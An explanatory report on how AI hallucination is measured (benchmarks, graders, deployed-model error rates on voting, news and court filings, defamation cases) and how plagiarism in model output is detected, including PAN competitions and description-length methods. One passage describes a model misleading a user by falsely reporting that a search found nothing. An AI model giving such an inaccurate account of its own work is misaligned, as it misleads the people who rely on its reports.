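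A model's quiz score is weak evidence of its error rate in ordinary use, because test writers choose questions that are difficult and have a clear answer. A quiz also can't show whether the model will accurately report what an uploaded contract says, or how many errors it will make in a page of text.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

In other tests, the tester gives the model a document and a task, such as summarising a contract or answering a question from it, and tells the model to use only that document. A grader then checks each statement in the reply against the document and marks it as supported, contradicted or absent. The result is either the share of supported statements or the share of replies with no unsupported statements. RAGTruth, which uses retrieved passages, and FACTS Grounding, which uses long documents, are tests of this type.

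The theory of one-off facts doesn't apply to errors a model makes about a document it has been given. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict or embellish the document, since a checker could compare the output with the document and filter out the errors. In principle, the rate of these errors could fall to zero, but models still make them, even when told to use only the document.

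A reply can get a perfect faithfulness score and still be false. If the contract gives the wrong delivery date, a faithful summary repeats it. A correct statement from the model's general knowledge counts as an error if it isn't in the document. Omissions usually don't lower the score, so a summary that leaves out the penalty clause can pass. A model that copies whole paragraphs of the document also gets a perfect score, even if the copying is plagiarism.

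### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography or a medical overview has no single reference answer, so tests such as FActScore and LongFact split the reply into claims. "Born in Leeds in 1950, she trained as a chemist" becomes three claims, about the place, the year and the training. The grader searches an encyclopedia or the web and decides whether the evidence supports each claim. The basic score is the share of supported claims.

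Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, of which 17 are supported, two are contradicted, and one can't be verified. The score is 85% if the unverifiable claim counts as an error and 89% if the tester leaves it out. Kalai and colleagues fit long answers into their theory by counting the whole reply as an error if it contains any falsehood, so under their rule the biography fails. Long replies often fail under this rule. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, about 45% of replies with 30 claims will contain at least one error.

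Scoring replies by their share of supported claims also favors replies that make few claims. A reply with five safe claims scores 100% but may be useless, so some tests also count the supported facts in each reply. Tests usually give all claims equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong dose.

Splitting a text into claims is difficult. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that it isn't obvious where one claim ends and the next begins, or which claims can be checked, and that the work grows with the length of the text. Reasoning chains are even harder. If a model writes that Everest is in Arizona and corrects itself two sentences later, the chain as a whole is arguably accurate but one of its claims is false. True claims can also mislead in combination, for example when two correct sentences in the wrong order suggest that a man resigned because of a scandal that came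 later.

### How reliable are automatic graders?

Language models grade short answers well. Moon labelled 240 random replies without knowing which model had written them, then settled the labels with the help of a second blind rater, a Claude model. The main grader, a mid-sized Qwen model, agreed with these labels on 97.1% of the replies, compared with 83.8% for a program that searched for the reference answer as a string. On a further 60 replies, chosen because the Qwen model and the string search disagreed, the Qwen model matched the labels 86.7% of the time and the string search 10%.

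The choice of grader can change a study's conclusions. Grading with the string search changed two of Moon's findings, both about whether the models' decisions matched other signs of their confidence.

Even 97.1% labeling accuracy may not be enough when errors are rare. In 1,000 replies, about 29 labels would be wrong. If 50 of the replies were really false and all the wrong labels went in the same direction, the measured rate could be as low as 2.1% or as high as 7.9%. An error of this size hardly matters when comparing a model that is wrong 35% of the time with one that is wrong 10% of the time, but it can easily reverse the order of two models at 4% and 5%.

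Moon's figure is for short replies to questions with known answers. A grader that checks text claim by claim must split the text correctly, find the right evidence and read it correctly, and an error at any step can make the verdict wrong. Kalai and colleagues add that a language model used as a grader may accept a confident bluff as correct. Testers should therefore have people check a sample of verdicts for each new type of task.

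### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Several authors have argued that hallucination is inevitable, some of them on the basis of limits on what any program can compute. Kalai and colleagues offer a counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn against reading their bound as proof that hallucination is inevitable, since the bound applies to calibrated models and later training can trade some calibration for fewer errors.

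The reply is correct but proves less than it may seem to. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that the important measure is how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. A model that always abstains answers none, and the database program answers very few.

Guo and Li show that a model with limited memory gives some falsehoods the same confidence as facts, so no confidence threshold can separate them. A model that must answer everything from its weights will therefore make errors. Letting it abstain can reduce false answers about random facts, but the model will also forget or refuse to state more true facts unless it gets more memory or can look things up.

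The effect of letting a model abstain depends on how well it can tell what it knows. When Moon forced small models to answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions. When they could reply "I abstain", they did so 91% of the time on average, so they must have declined many questions they would have answered correctly.

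## How often do deployed models fabricate, and who is harmed?

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model in late 2026, gets about one question in eight wrong on a difficult test of factual recall. In October 2026, seven popular chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in seven questions about how to vote. OpenAI has reported that less than 1% of the claims in one model's replies were false. These figures can all be right, because they come from different questions and the first two are shares of answers, while OpenAI's is a share of individual claims.

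### Current rates

The recall test is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Models answer questions on business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering without searching the web. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, which also include partly right answers and abstentions.

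At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy in the test, 79%, and the best net score, 67, so about 12% of its responses were wrong. Those wrong answers were about 57% of the responses that weren't correct, which is its hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. They answered fewer than 4% of the questions wrongly, but their net scores were lower than Fable's, so they can't have answered more than about two-thirds correctly. Fable is probably better for users who will check the answers, and Gemini for users who can't.

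A model can have a low hallucination rate without storing many facts. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. In an earlier table from Artificial Analysis, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Models this small store few facts, so they presumably declined to answer most of the questions.

The top net score has risen quickly, from slightly above zero when the test came out in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025) to 67 now. At launch, even the best models gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the rise understates the improvement.

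Newer models don't always make fewer errors, though. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without sources. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. An earlier 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much more cautious. On ECLeKTic, a multilingual test without web access, it answered 12.1% of all questions wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to its system card. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.)

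OpenAI has measured errors on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2 Thinking, released in December 2025, were false and 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. The model could search the web in this test. Without web access, its average error rate was 10.9%, according to *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a review of the release. This figure is probably also a share of replies.

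OpenAI's later announcements are harder to use. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records the company's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant produces 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. This relative figure could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, and gave the internal hallucination benchmark as one example.

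### Why one model can have several rates

The table gives the main figures with their denominators.

| Model | Test | Web search? | Rate | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | No | About 12% | All questions |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | No | About 57% | Questions not answered correctly |
| Gemini 4, two versions | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | No | 4% | Questions not answered correctly |
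| Claude Mythos Preview | ECLeKTic | No | 12.1% | All questions |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Prompts like ChatGPT conversations | Yes | 0.8% | Claims |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Prompts like ChatGPT conversations | Yes | 5.8% | Replies (at least one major error) |

The two figures for GPT-5.2 are closer than they look. A reply that makes seven claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being false, has a 5.5% chance of containing at least one false claim.

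Changing the prompts or the grading can matter just as much. In a 2025 chart, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Thinking, with browsing on, hallucinated in 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of replies. When OpenAI compared the same model with GPT-5.2 a few months later, Aigazine reports, the rates for GPT-5 Thinking were 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of replies. The rate per claim had fallen by about three-quarters, while the rate per reply had risen by about half. The model was nominally the same, so the change probably came from the test.

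Scores also vary with the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Fable 5.2's net score drops from 67 at the highest setting to 64 two settings lower. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives the best score across effort settings, as Fortune notes, so a user on a lower setting may get worse results.

### Wrong answers about voting

Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, ran the largest recent test of chatbots on questions that the public asks. Its founder describes the test in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit's contractor took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. By late October,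 it had collected 151,872 answers on 63 close races.

In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all types of question, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. On voting questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When the researchers asked in Spanish, the chatbots failed to answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

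NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), includes the companies' replies. Anthropic pointed out that part of the research used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI said a different experiment, in which NPR pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates, was unrepresentative of how voters use ChatGPT.

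Claude's poor result is surprising given that Fable 5.2 led the recall test. The difference may be partly because registration deadlines change and vary by state, so a correct answer depends more on finding the current rule than on remembering facts. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Other election tests produced higher figures, partly because they counted more kinds of fault. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The *Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and examined more than 3,000 of the guides. The chatbots left out the congressional district 48% of the time, which is not a hallucination, but ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri address included a Senate race that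 didn't exist. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) adds that many errors came from websites that were themselves wrong and seemed to be partly AI-written.

An error rate doesn't measure how many people end up believing something false. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied people who used chatbots to look up political issues around the 2024 general election, and found that they learned about as much as people who used search engines. This is somewhat reassuring about general political knowledge, but a chatbot that gives someone the wrong election date could still cause them to miss the vote.

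### Wrong answers about the news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs in 14 languages and judged the answers. The audit dates from October 2025, so its figures are for earlier versions of these assistants.

Of more than 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, and Heise's *European Broadcasting Union* reports that the share rises to 81% when lesser faults are included. Neither figure is a hallucination rate. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. The 20% figure is the relevant one here. Gemini's result of 76% was the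 worst of the four, but it came mainly from poor sourcing, so it doesn't show that Gemini stated the most falsehoods.

Some errors were answers that had been correct but were out of date. DW, the German international broadcaster, found that an assistant named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office.

### Courts and clients

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge remarked that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions about such material. The database had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves.

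The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. However, part of the decline may be due to delays in adding cases to the database, in which case the latest counts may still rise. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting this year's cases from the current total leaves 944 from earlier years, so more than 200 of those were probably added late.

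The database can't show how often models invent cases. Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so he misses any that nobody noticed. More importantly, nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI. The 2,334 cases would be about one in 43 if there were 100,000 such filings, but one in 4,300 if there were ten million. Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

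Smaller counts have the same limitation and also differ in what they include. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. A barrister's collection for the whole UK has 100 entries, but it also covers earlier years and includes suspected and disputed cases. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors.

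Specialist legal software also hallucinates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval. Charlotin's entries for April 2026 include filings that cite invented cases and name products from LexisNexis and CoCounsel as the source.

The individual cases are better evidence of how serious the harm can be. A Georgia court had sentenced Hannah Payne to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, and she asked for a new trial. An assistant district attorney used AI software to draft the briefs opposing her request and a proposed order for the judge to sign, and didn't check the citations. In September 2025 the judge denied the new trial in an order that cited nonexistent cases and real cases that didn't support the points they were cited for.

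When Georgia's Supreme Court heard Payne's appeal in March 2026, the prosecutor said she didn't believe the bad citations had been in her draft. Nine days later she acknowledged that she had used AI without verifying the results and identified twelve bad citations beyond the nine the court had listed.

In its 5 May opinion in *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the court suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months. To return, she must complete 12 extra hours of legal training, including on the proper use of AI, and petition for reinstatement. The court also admonished her and the district attorney's office, though two justices dissented from the admonishment of the district attorney. It threw out the order against Payne and told the trial court to issue a new one, which neither side's lawyers may write.

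The prosecutor's mistake therefore made Payne and the family of the man she killed wait longer for a decision on a life sentence. It also led to a new rule elsewhere in the state. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reported in October that the Superior Court of Cherokee County requires anyone who uses AI in a filing to disclose it.

A lawyer's invented citations can harm the client. A federal judge in New York ended a lawsuit as a sanction for them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that he then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the citations. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that didn't exist. But many people in Charlotin's database who represented themselves received only a warning.

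### Researchers

Invented references also appear in scientific papers. They waste the time of readers who look for them, and they can credit real scientists with work they never did. In January 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero reported that it had checked the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and confirmed about 100 invented references in 51 of them.

This count can be expressed as a rate, about 1.1% of papers. That isn't a model's hallucination rate, because some authors will have used no AI and others will have removed invented references before submitting. The conference's organisers replied that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, which is fair, but a false reference does show that nobody checked it.

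In 2025, Jake Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o, by then an older model, write literature reviews on three mental disorders. Of the 176 references, 35 (about 20%) were invented. The share was 6% for major depression but 28% and 29% for two less studied disorders. That pattern fits the argument that models invent more about topics their training text covers less, but the overall rate is out of date.

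### People falsely accused

In the best-known defamation case, a journalist asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, found it was untrue and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, having seen ChatGPT's warnings, wouldn't have taken the statement as fact. She also found that Walters hadn't shown either that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

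The decision does not rule out claims in which someone believed the falsehood. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary in its search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year after its chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on whether it was liable. Starbuck sued Google that October over other false accusations.

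People can also use European data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, whether or not anyone believed the errors. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could block information about him but couldn't correct the date.

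In 2025 noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of murdering two of his sons. ChatGPT's reply also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which had since gained web search. Search may well stop ChatGPT from repeating the story, but noyb objected that the false information could still be in the model.

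False accusations by a language model can be extremely rare and still harm many people. If one reply in ten million falsely accused a real person of a crime, ordinary benchmarks would be too small to detect the problem, but a service that produced a billion replies a day would make about 100 such accusations daily.

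## When is a model's output plagiarism, and how is it detected?

To show that a model's output is plagiarized, a tester has to find the earlier work, decide how much similarity is too much, and rule out coincidence. By contrast, a tester can often show that a statement is false without knowing where it came from.

### Words, paraphrases and ideas

Lee and colleagues found verbatim copying, paraphrase and reused ideas in text from GPT-2, and defined each so that a program could search for it. A verbatim copy reproduces a passage word for word. A paraphrase replaces words with synonyms, changes the word order, or comes from translating a sentence into another language and back. A reused idea restates the main point of a passage in a longer or shorter form, such as a summary.

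They chose GPT-2 because an open reconstruction of its training data existed. The test covered 120,000 generated documents, 10,000 for each combination of four model sizes and three sampling methods. It had three steps:

1. A search engine fetched the ten training documents most similar to the generated one.
2. An alignment program looked for matching passages in each pair. An exact match had to be at least 256 characters long.
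3. For suspected paraphrases, further models checked that the sentences meant the same and contained the same names, dates and numbers.

The search found 1,193 distinct reused passages, of which 388 were verbatim copies, 507 were paraphrases and 298 reused an idea. When the largest GPT-2 sampled from all possible tokens, about 1.5% of its documents contained plagiarism. Smaller versions generally had lower rates. Sampling only from the more likely tokens raised the rate, perhaps because it favours memorised continuations.

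The researchers also fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on papers about COVID-19. Under one sampling method, the 10,000 documents it generated included 46 with text copied verbatim from those papers, 548 with paraphrases and 485 with reused ideas, so a test for exact copying would have missed most of the plagiarism. Many of the papers closely resembled one another, and removing 11,120 of the most similar ones before training cut the share of documents with paraphrases from 6.0% to 4.1%.

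These counts are probably too low. In a trial with known cases, the detector missed 13% of the exact copies, about a fifth of the paraphrases and 70% of the reused ideas. The matches it did report for reused ideas may not all involve somebody's distinctive idea. In one example, a GPT-2 model trained on patents described a system for choosing advertisements from a user's behaviour, and the detector matched this to a patent claim on the same subject, though many inventors could have written something similar.

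Commercial plagiarism checkers have even more trouble detecting borrowed ideas. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-3 further trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The checker Turnitin found only 5% similarity between the model's answers and a collection that included those works, and testers usually consider anything below 10% to 15% ordinary. Yet the answers arguably used Dennett's ideas without crediting him.

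### Who is the plagiarist?

Lee and colleagues call such reuse plagiarism without considering intent. Many people would object that plagiarism is a form of dishonesty, and that a program can't be dishonest. On this view, nobody plagiarised the journalist in the eel example, because the student didn't know about the magazine article.

In *Why so many plagiarists are in denial about what they did wrong*, Philip Reed argues that plagiarism is more like speeding than theft, because a driver can break the speed limit without meaning to. As a university dean, he handled many cases in which students said they hadn't meant to plagiarise. He thinks most plagiarism is half-intentional, as when someone pastes a sentence into their notes without quotation marks and later takes it for their own. The comparison supports calling a model's output plagiarism, but it doesn't make the model responsible, because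 the model is like the car, and police fine the driver.

The US Office of Research Integrity defines plagiarism as taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit, in the rule it has applied to federally funded health research since January 2026 (ORI (2025)). The definition doesn't include intent, but to find someone guilty of misconduct, an institution must also show that they acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, where "recklessly" means with indifference to a known risk. A researcher who knows that chat models sometimes copy might well meet that standard if they never check the output, but probably wouldn't if they searched the literature and found nothing.

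Journals and teachers mostly hold the user responsible, because somebody has to answer for the text. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, guidance from an international committee of medical journal editors, says that AI can't be an author and that humans must make sure AI-generated content contains no plagiarism. *The Robots are Here* (2023), a report on computing education, also treats the user as the author. It says that using AI-generated text doesn't plagiarize the people whose work trained the model, except in the rare cases where the model reproduces someone's work exactly. That exception looks too narrow, because Lee and colleagues found more paraphrases than exact copies.

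Users often can't find out whom they should credit. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which scholars ask a chat model for help with an argument and receive one that closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by Smith, which they have never read. If they had pasted Smith's paper into the chat, they would be at fault. But if the argument came from the model's weights, perhaps nobody in the conversation could tell that it was Smith's.

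Earp and colleagues distinguish two wrongs here. The scholars receive credit they haven't earned, and Smith doesn't get the credit she is due. Disclosing the use of AI corrects only the first. Earp and colleagues don't think the scholars have plagiarised in the conventional sense, and they consider it pointless to blame a model, so some of the blame seems to fall on no one. They also admit that Smith may not have been wronged at all, because a model might have arrived at the same argument if she had never written her paper. A well-known paper is more likely to have made a difference to the output.

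The developer is arguably to blame because it chose the training texts, built a system that keeps no record of its sources, and is usually the only party able to search the data. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* suggests that limits on using scientific work in commercial models may become necessary until the models credit their sources reliably. It also describes how a model can mislead an honest user, who asks whether a result is new, gets a reply that a search found nothing, and then announces a discovery. On the other hand, the developer doesn't see how a user presents a reply, and the user could still add a credit or leave the passage out.

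The definition of plagiarism used here applies to the output, so it leaves open who is to blame. This suits testing, because a detector can compare texts but can't measure intent.

### Matching words

Suppose a chat model reproduces a 120-word paragraph from the eel article but changes every twelfth word. The output matches 110 of the 120 words, or 92%, in ten runs of 11 words each.

The easiest test is to pick a length, such as 13 words, and check whether any sequence of that many consecutive words in the reply also occurs in the source. This is fast even for huge collections, because a program can look up each sequence in an index. But the test misses the altered paragraph, because every 13-word sequence in it contains at least one changed word. An 11-word test would catch it but would miss a paragraph with every eleventh word changed, and shorter sequences produce more false alarms.

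A related test measures the longest common substring, the longest unbroken stretch that two texts share. It gives a length instead of a yes or no, so the tester can see how close a text came to the limit. The longest stretch in the altered paragraph is 11 words, or roughly 65 characters, far below the 256 characters that Lee and colleagues required.

Near-verbatim recall allows for interruptions. A program aligns the two texts, counts the words that match in the same order, and divides by the length of the source:

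$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{matched words}}{\text{words in the source}} = \frac{110}{120} \approx 0.92$$

The program should ignore very short matches, since any two English texts share common words such as "the" and "of". The altered paragraph still scores 92% when the minimum match is five words, but zero when the minimum is 12.

Recall also depends on what the tester counts as the source. If the paragraph came from a 3,000-word article and the tester divides by the length of the whole article, recall is 3.7%, even though the model copied the paragraph almost word for word. Testers can avoid this problem by also reporting the number of matched words.

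### Comparing meaning

A thorough paraphrase may share few words with its source, so a detector has to compare what the passages mean. One way is to use an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

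The cosine similarity of two passages is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The tester flags every pair that scores above a chosen threshold. A threshold low enough to catch loose paraphrases will also flag passages written independently on the same subject, such as two biologists' descriptions of eel migration.

PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics, has tested this approach on a large scale. It ran plagiarism tasks from 2009 to 2015 and revived them in 2025 for text that language models had reworded. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe et al., 2025) describes a collection of 78,038 pairs of scientific papers. In 54,173 of these pairs, the organisers replaced 20% to 100% of one paper's paragraphs with paragraphs from the other that one of three language models had paraphrased. Entrants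 had to find these paragraphs and match each with its source.

Four teams took part. The best overall result came from an embedding model that the organisers added afterwards. Averaged over cases, it found 83% of the plagiarism (its recall), but only 45% of what it flagged was plagiarism (its precision). A program from 2012 that matches word sequences found just 5%. PAN combines the measures in a score called plagdet:

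$$\text{plagdet} = \frac{F_1}{\log_2(1 + \text{granularity})}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Granularity is the average number of times a detector reports each case it finds, so a detector that reports one copied paragraph as five fragments gets a lower score. The embedding model had an F₁ of 0.58 and a granularity of 1.15, which gives a plagdet of 0.53. In 2014, most entrants had scored above 0.8 on that year's task.

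The 2025 detectors also did badly on an older PAN collection. The embedding model's recall fell to 42%, and one team's fell from 56% to 4%. The 2012 program did best on the older data, with a precision of 93%, though it found only 24% of the cases. So a good score on one collection is weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

People also struggle to detect paraphrased plagiarism. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, reports human accuracy of 78.4% on cases from Wikipedia and 55.7% on scientific papers, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained to recognise different types of paraphrase reached 89.6% and 66.5%.

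### How much does the source help?

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, measure how much easier a suspect text becomes to predict once a model has read the possible source. A text's description length is the sum of −log P over its tokens, the same quantity that training tries to reduce. A predictable text has a short description. The researchers compute this length twice, without the source and with it in the model's context, and take the difference:

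$$D = \sum_{t} \log \frac{P(w_t \mid S, w_{<t})}{P(w_t \mid w_{<t})}$$

Here w_t is a token of the suspect text, w_{<t} is the text before it, and S is the possible source. If the model gives an unusual word in the eel paragraph a probability of 0.02 without the magazine article and 0.5 with it, that word adds log 25, or about 3.2. A word that is equally predictable either way adds nothing, so stock phrases contribute little. The detector averages the gains over the whole text, or averages only the largest gains so that a single copied paragraph still shows up in a long paper.

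To check that the gain came from the reused material, the researchers took 300 pairs of papers and replaced part or all of the relevant source passages with unrelated news text. The gain on plagiarised passages rose as they kept more of the real source, while the gain on new passages stayed near zero.

Several methods were then compared on 6,791 pairs from PAN 2025. The detector only had to decide whether a pair involved reuse, which is easier than finding the reused paragraphs.

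| Method | Plagiarised pairs found | Innocent pairs flagged | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching short character sequences | 96% | 39% | 0.90 |
| Keyword matching | 95% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Embedding similarity | 95% | 66% | 0.85 |
| A small chat model asked to judge | 100% | More than 99% | 0.83 |
| Description-length gain | 97% | 20% | 0.94 |

About 70% of the pairs were plagiarised, so a detector that labels every pair as plagiarism gets an F₁ of 0.83. The chat model did nearly that. The new method was much better, but it still flagged one in five of the pairs that weren't plagiarised. That error rate is far too high to accuse anyone without a human check.

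The method is also slow, because a language model has to process every possible source together with the suspect text. It may be less sensitive when the scoring model has memorised the source, since the model would then predict the copied words well without seeing the source. Guo and colleagues add that a gain doesn't prove where a text came from, because a shared topic or terminology can also produce one.

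In 2026, the organisers of PAN's plagiarism detection task put more weight on finding sources, because the exact borders of a plagiarised paragraph matter less when a model can reword everything (*Overview of PAN 2026*, 2026). Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues used four language models to imitate someone who wants to produce papers with little effort and avoid detection (*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, 2026). Six teams sent in 26 submissions, which significantly outperformed the three baselines.

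PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026* lists scores for those baselines from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing the true sources nearer the top of a list of ten. Keyword search scored 0.553 and embeddings 0.391. Guo and colleagues report 0.83 on 200 suspect papers and 86,822 possible sources. They used searches that needed less compute to pick 1,000 candidates for each paper, then used the description-length gain to help reorder them. In their tests, an embedding search that compared single sentences with chunks of each source reached 0.74, so scores may depend heavily on how a tester divides the texts.

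### False alarms

Identical wording isn't always plagiarism. There are few ways to say that a lab kept its samples at room temperature, and ORI's definition of plagiarism excludes the limited use of identical phrases for common methods. A correctly credited quotation isn't plagiarism either, so Lee and colleagues left out sentences in quotation marks. A tester who does this should still check the credit, since a model may name the wrong author.

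Licence texts and website notices cause many exact matches. Part of a copyright statement from the medical publisher BMJ appeared 588 times in the COVID-19 papers, and the GPT-2 model trained on them reproduced it. The original GPT-2 had memorised a newsletter sign-up notice that occurred up to 9,978 times in its training data. Since nobody expects credit for such text, a tester could discard every string that appears in hundreds of documents. However, this would also discard famous poems and widely reposted articles, which a model is especially likely to have memorised.

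Shared facts are harder to filter out. Two reporters who cover the same flood will give the same place names, times and number of deaths. Guo and colleagues tested detectors on 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same event or topic and counted every flagged pair as a false alarm. Keyword matching flagged 71% of them. The average description-length gain flagged 63%, even though it had done well on the scientific papers. A classifier based on how the gains were spread across the tokens flagged only two pairs.

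That result is impressive, but it comes from a different version of the detector than the one in the table, and a detector that is more tolerant of shared topics may miss real plagiarism. The count of false alarms is also approximate, because newspapers often print the same agency report, so some of the flagged pairs may really have shared text.

### Why the tester needs the training data

A tester who suspects a specific source can check for plagiarism by comparing the model's reply with that source. For example, comparing the eel paragraph with the magazine article is enough to show that the paragraph is an uncredited copy. Measuring how often a model copies is much harder, because the tester has to search everything the model could have copied from. If the search covers only part of the training data, finding no match doesn't show that the text is original.

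OpenAI hadn't released GPT-2's training data, so Lee and colleagues searched a reconstruction of it and would have missed any passage that the reconstruction lacked. Limiting the search to the ten most similar documents made little difference. In a check on the largest GPT-2, the plagiarism rate was 1.46% with five documents and 1.54% with thirty.

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* points out that none of the major commercial models has public training data. IBM has released the data for its Granite models, and the Olmo models are also open. For other models, a tester can use a large collection of web pages, books and papers as a substitute. A match shows that the text existed earlier, but not that the model trained on that copy. Even full access to the training data wouldn't settle every case, since the data may contain a supposedly new proof in different words or another language.

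### Copied text and AI-written text

Software that estimates whether an AI wrote a text doesn't detect plagiarism. PAN runs a separate competition for such software, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, in which entrants decide whether a human or a machine wrote a text but don't have to find a source.

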